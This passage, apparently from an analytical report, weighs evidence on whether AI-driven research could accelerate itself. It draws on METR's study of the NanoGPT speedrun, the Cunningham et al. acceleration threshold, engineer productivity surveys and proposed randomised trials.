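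The contest data lacked a series for effort. In its July 2026 study of the contest, METR interviewed two people who had set 25 of the records. They estimated that six of those records, which together gave a 9.8 per cent gain, took 142 hours of work in total. METR also had a Claude model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six were too low, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.62). This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, or roughly 2,500 dollars at 150 dollars an hour.

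METR found that this price hardly changed while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If each gain costs the same no matter how efficient the software already is, β is close to zero, and r is very large for any normal value of λ. METR doubts that the price would stay this stable over a wider range.

One doubling of efficiency is also too little to estimate r reliably. With λ = 1, r is above 1 if the research needed for a 1 per cent gain less than doubles when efficiency doubles. METR's correction factor is uncertain by a factor of 2.4. This uncertainty would cancel out if the correction were the same for all records. But if the correction rose from the bottom of its interval to the top over the one doubling, the true β would be 1.3 and r would be 0.77. Over five doublings, the same rise would produce a β of only 0.26.

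The contest has seen about five doublings, but during the first four or so, a 1 per cent gain cost only about 200 dollars, because contributors mostly brought in or adapted techniques that others had already developed. If those early records are included, the price rises more than twelvefold and r is about 0.7, whereas the later records alone give a flat price and a very large r. The estimate therefore depends on how much outside research is counted, even with every record public.

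A count of human hours also misses recent work by AI agents, which the contest credits with four of the records up to April 2026 (METR, 2026).

Some of the contest's results carry over to the largest models. Contestants invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and other developers have since widely adopted it. But research on the largest models may face different constraints. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether a shortage of compute would hold back research on models whose test runs cost millions of dollars.

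AI agents are also improving too quickly for a single measurement to stay current. METR had agents start from the contest's 78th record, with budgets of up to 10,000 dollars. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In August, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reported 153 runs on a related contest for training methods. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. Memory may explain part of such gains, since METR found that models starting from an old record sometimes reproduced later records they had seen in training.

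The contest may be most useful for estimating r as a place to run the trial described above. With agents as the teams and METR's limit of $10,000 a run, 26 runs would cost at most $260,000, about what METR estimates all the human work on the contest was worth.

### Measuring the feedback itself

Cunningham and colleagues also put numbers into their condition for acceleration, which is that r times the response of AI capabilities to software efficiency times the response of research effort to AI capabilities must exceed 1. They measure capabilities in units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

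The calibration has three steps:

1. Their estimate of r is 1.
2. Each log unit of training compute adds about 6.5 ECI units. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a log unit of software efficiency adds the same amount.
3. The condition therefore holds if one more ECI unit raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

They then estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per unit. On this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

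Both numbers are sensitive to their assumptions. The 15 per cent threshold depends on r, which is hard to estimate. If r were 2, as tenfold efficiency growth implies, the threshold would fall to 7.7 per cent, below the present 9 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with the productivity gain over the same 16 units.

| Productivity gain over 16 units | Gain per unit | r needed for acceleration |
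|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey of technical workers) | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2 times (high end of that survey) | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 9% | 1.8 |
| 12 times | 15% | 1.0 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. Counting code is not an easy substitute for surveys. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half gets no faster, even instant coding would only double output. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to convert the code figure into a research gain, but says that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

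The 9 per cent figure is also for labour alone, whereas the threshold applies to all research effort. With a labour weight of 0.33, a fourfold gain in labour over 16 units raises total effort by only about 3 per cent a unit. However, this average can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four units alone, the latest gain in labour would be 17 per cent a unit.

Spending data would provide a check that doesn't rely on opinion. Cunningham and colleagues show that the gain in research effort per ECI unit equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much one unit is worth in extra AI researchers. Older estimates imply that a unit is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. With r at 1, the condition would require AI researchers to take up at least half of all research spending, and at the low end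 of the range even the whole budget would not be quite enough. No company publishes this share, so disclosing it would be especially valuable.

A randomised trial could measure the labour part directly. Detecting a 15 per cent difference between two models one ECI unit apart would take about 400 people if their results vary by 0.5 log units. With models eight units apart, about 34 people would be enough to distinguish a gain of 15 per cent per unit from one of 9 per cent. Companies could repeat the trial with each new generation of models, and the trend would show whether the feedback was approaching the threshold. The weakness of such trials is that AI probably helps more than usual on tasks short enough to include in them.

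### Signs that might come sooner

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, posted on LessWrong in January 2026, lists events that would suggest that software alone could drive rapid acceleration. It treats the following as strong evidence:

- Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit.
- A good randomised study, or one that separates labour from compute, finds that gains from research labour compound.
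- Researchers with little compute, such as academics or Chinese labs under export controls, keep making large contributions.
- Methods developed in small experiments work in large training runs.

Large gains from AI coding tools are weaker evidence because, according to the post, judgement about what to research will probably be the main constraint once AI can do the coding. This is a reason to be cautious about the 9 per cent figure, which comes from engineers.

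The sign involving chips resembles the breaks in research input that would most help a statistical estimate. If experimental compute stopped growing while AI labour kept rising, the pace of progress would show how far labour can replace compute. The sign about small experiments has already partly appeared, since the Muon optimizer came from the NanoGPT speedrun. But we can't infer much from one success about how many small-scale ideas fail at larger sizes, and researchers rarely publish failures.

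Unlike the 15 per cent threshold, these signs have no numbers attached, so two people could disagree about whether an event had met the condition. The signs also partly overlap, because a lab that succeeds with little compute often does so by using methods from small experiments. According to the post, reasonably decisive evidence should arrive by 2030, about two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The post also notes that existing transparency laws don't require companies to disclose most of this evidence.

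A commenter on the post questions whether returns to human research are informative at all. On this view, a rapid takeoff would depend on some mental ability that AI can expand but people can't, such as learning from far fewer experiments. The effects of that ability wouldn't show until AI began to expand it. The post's author replies that early AI researchers may work much like a large human workforce, so low returns now would still make a takeoff less likely to begin.
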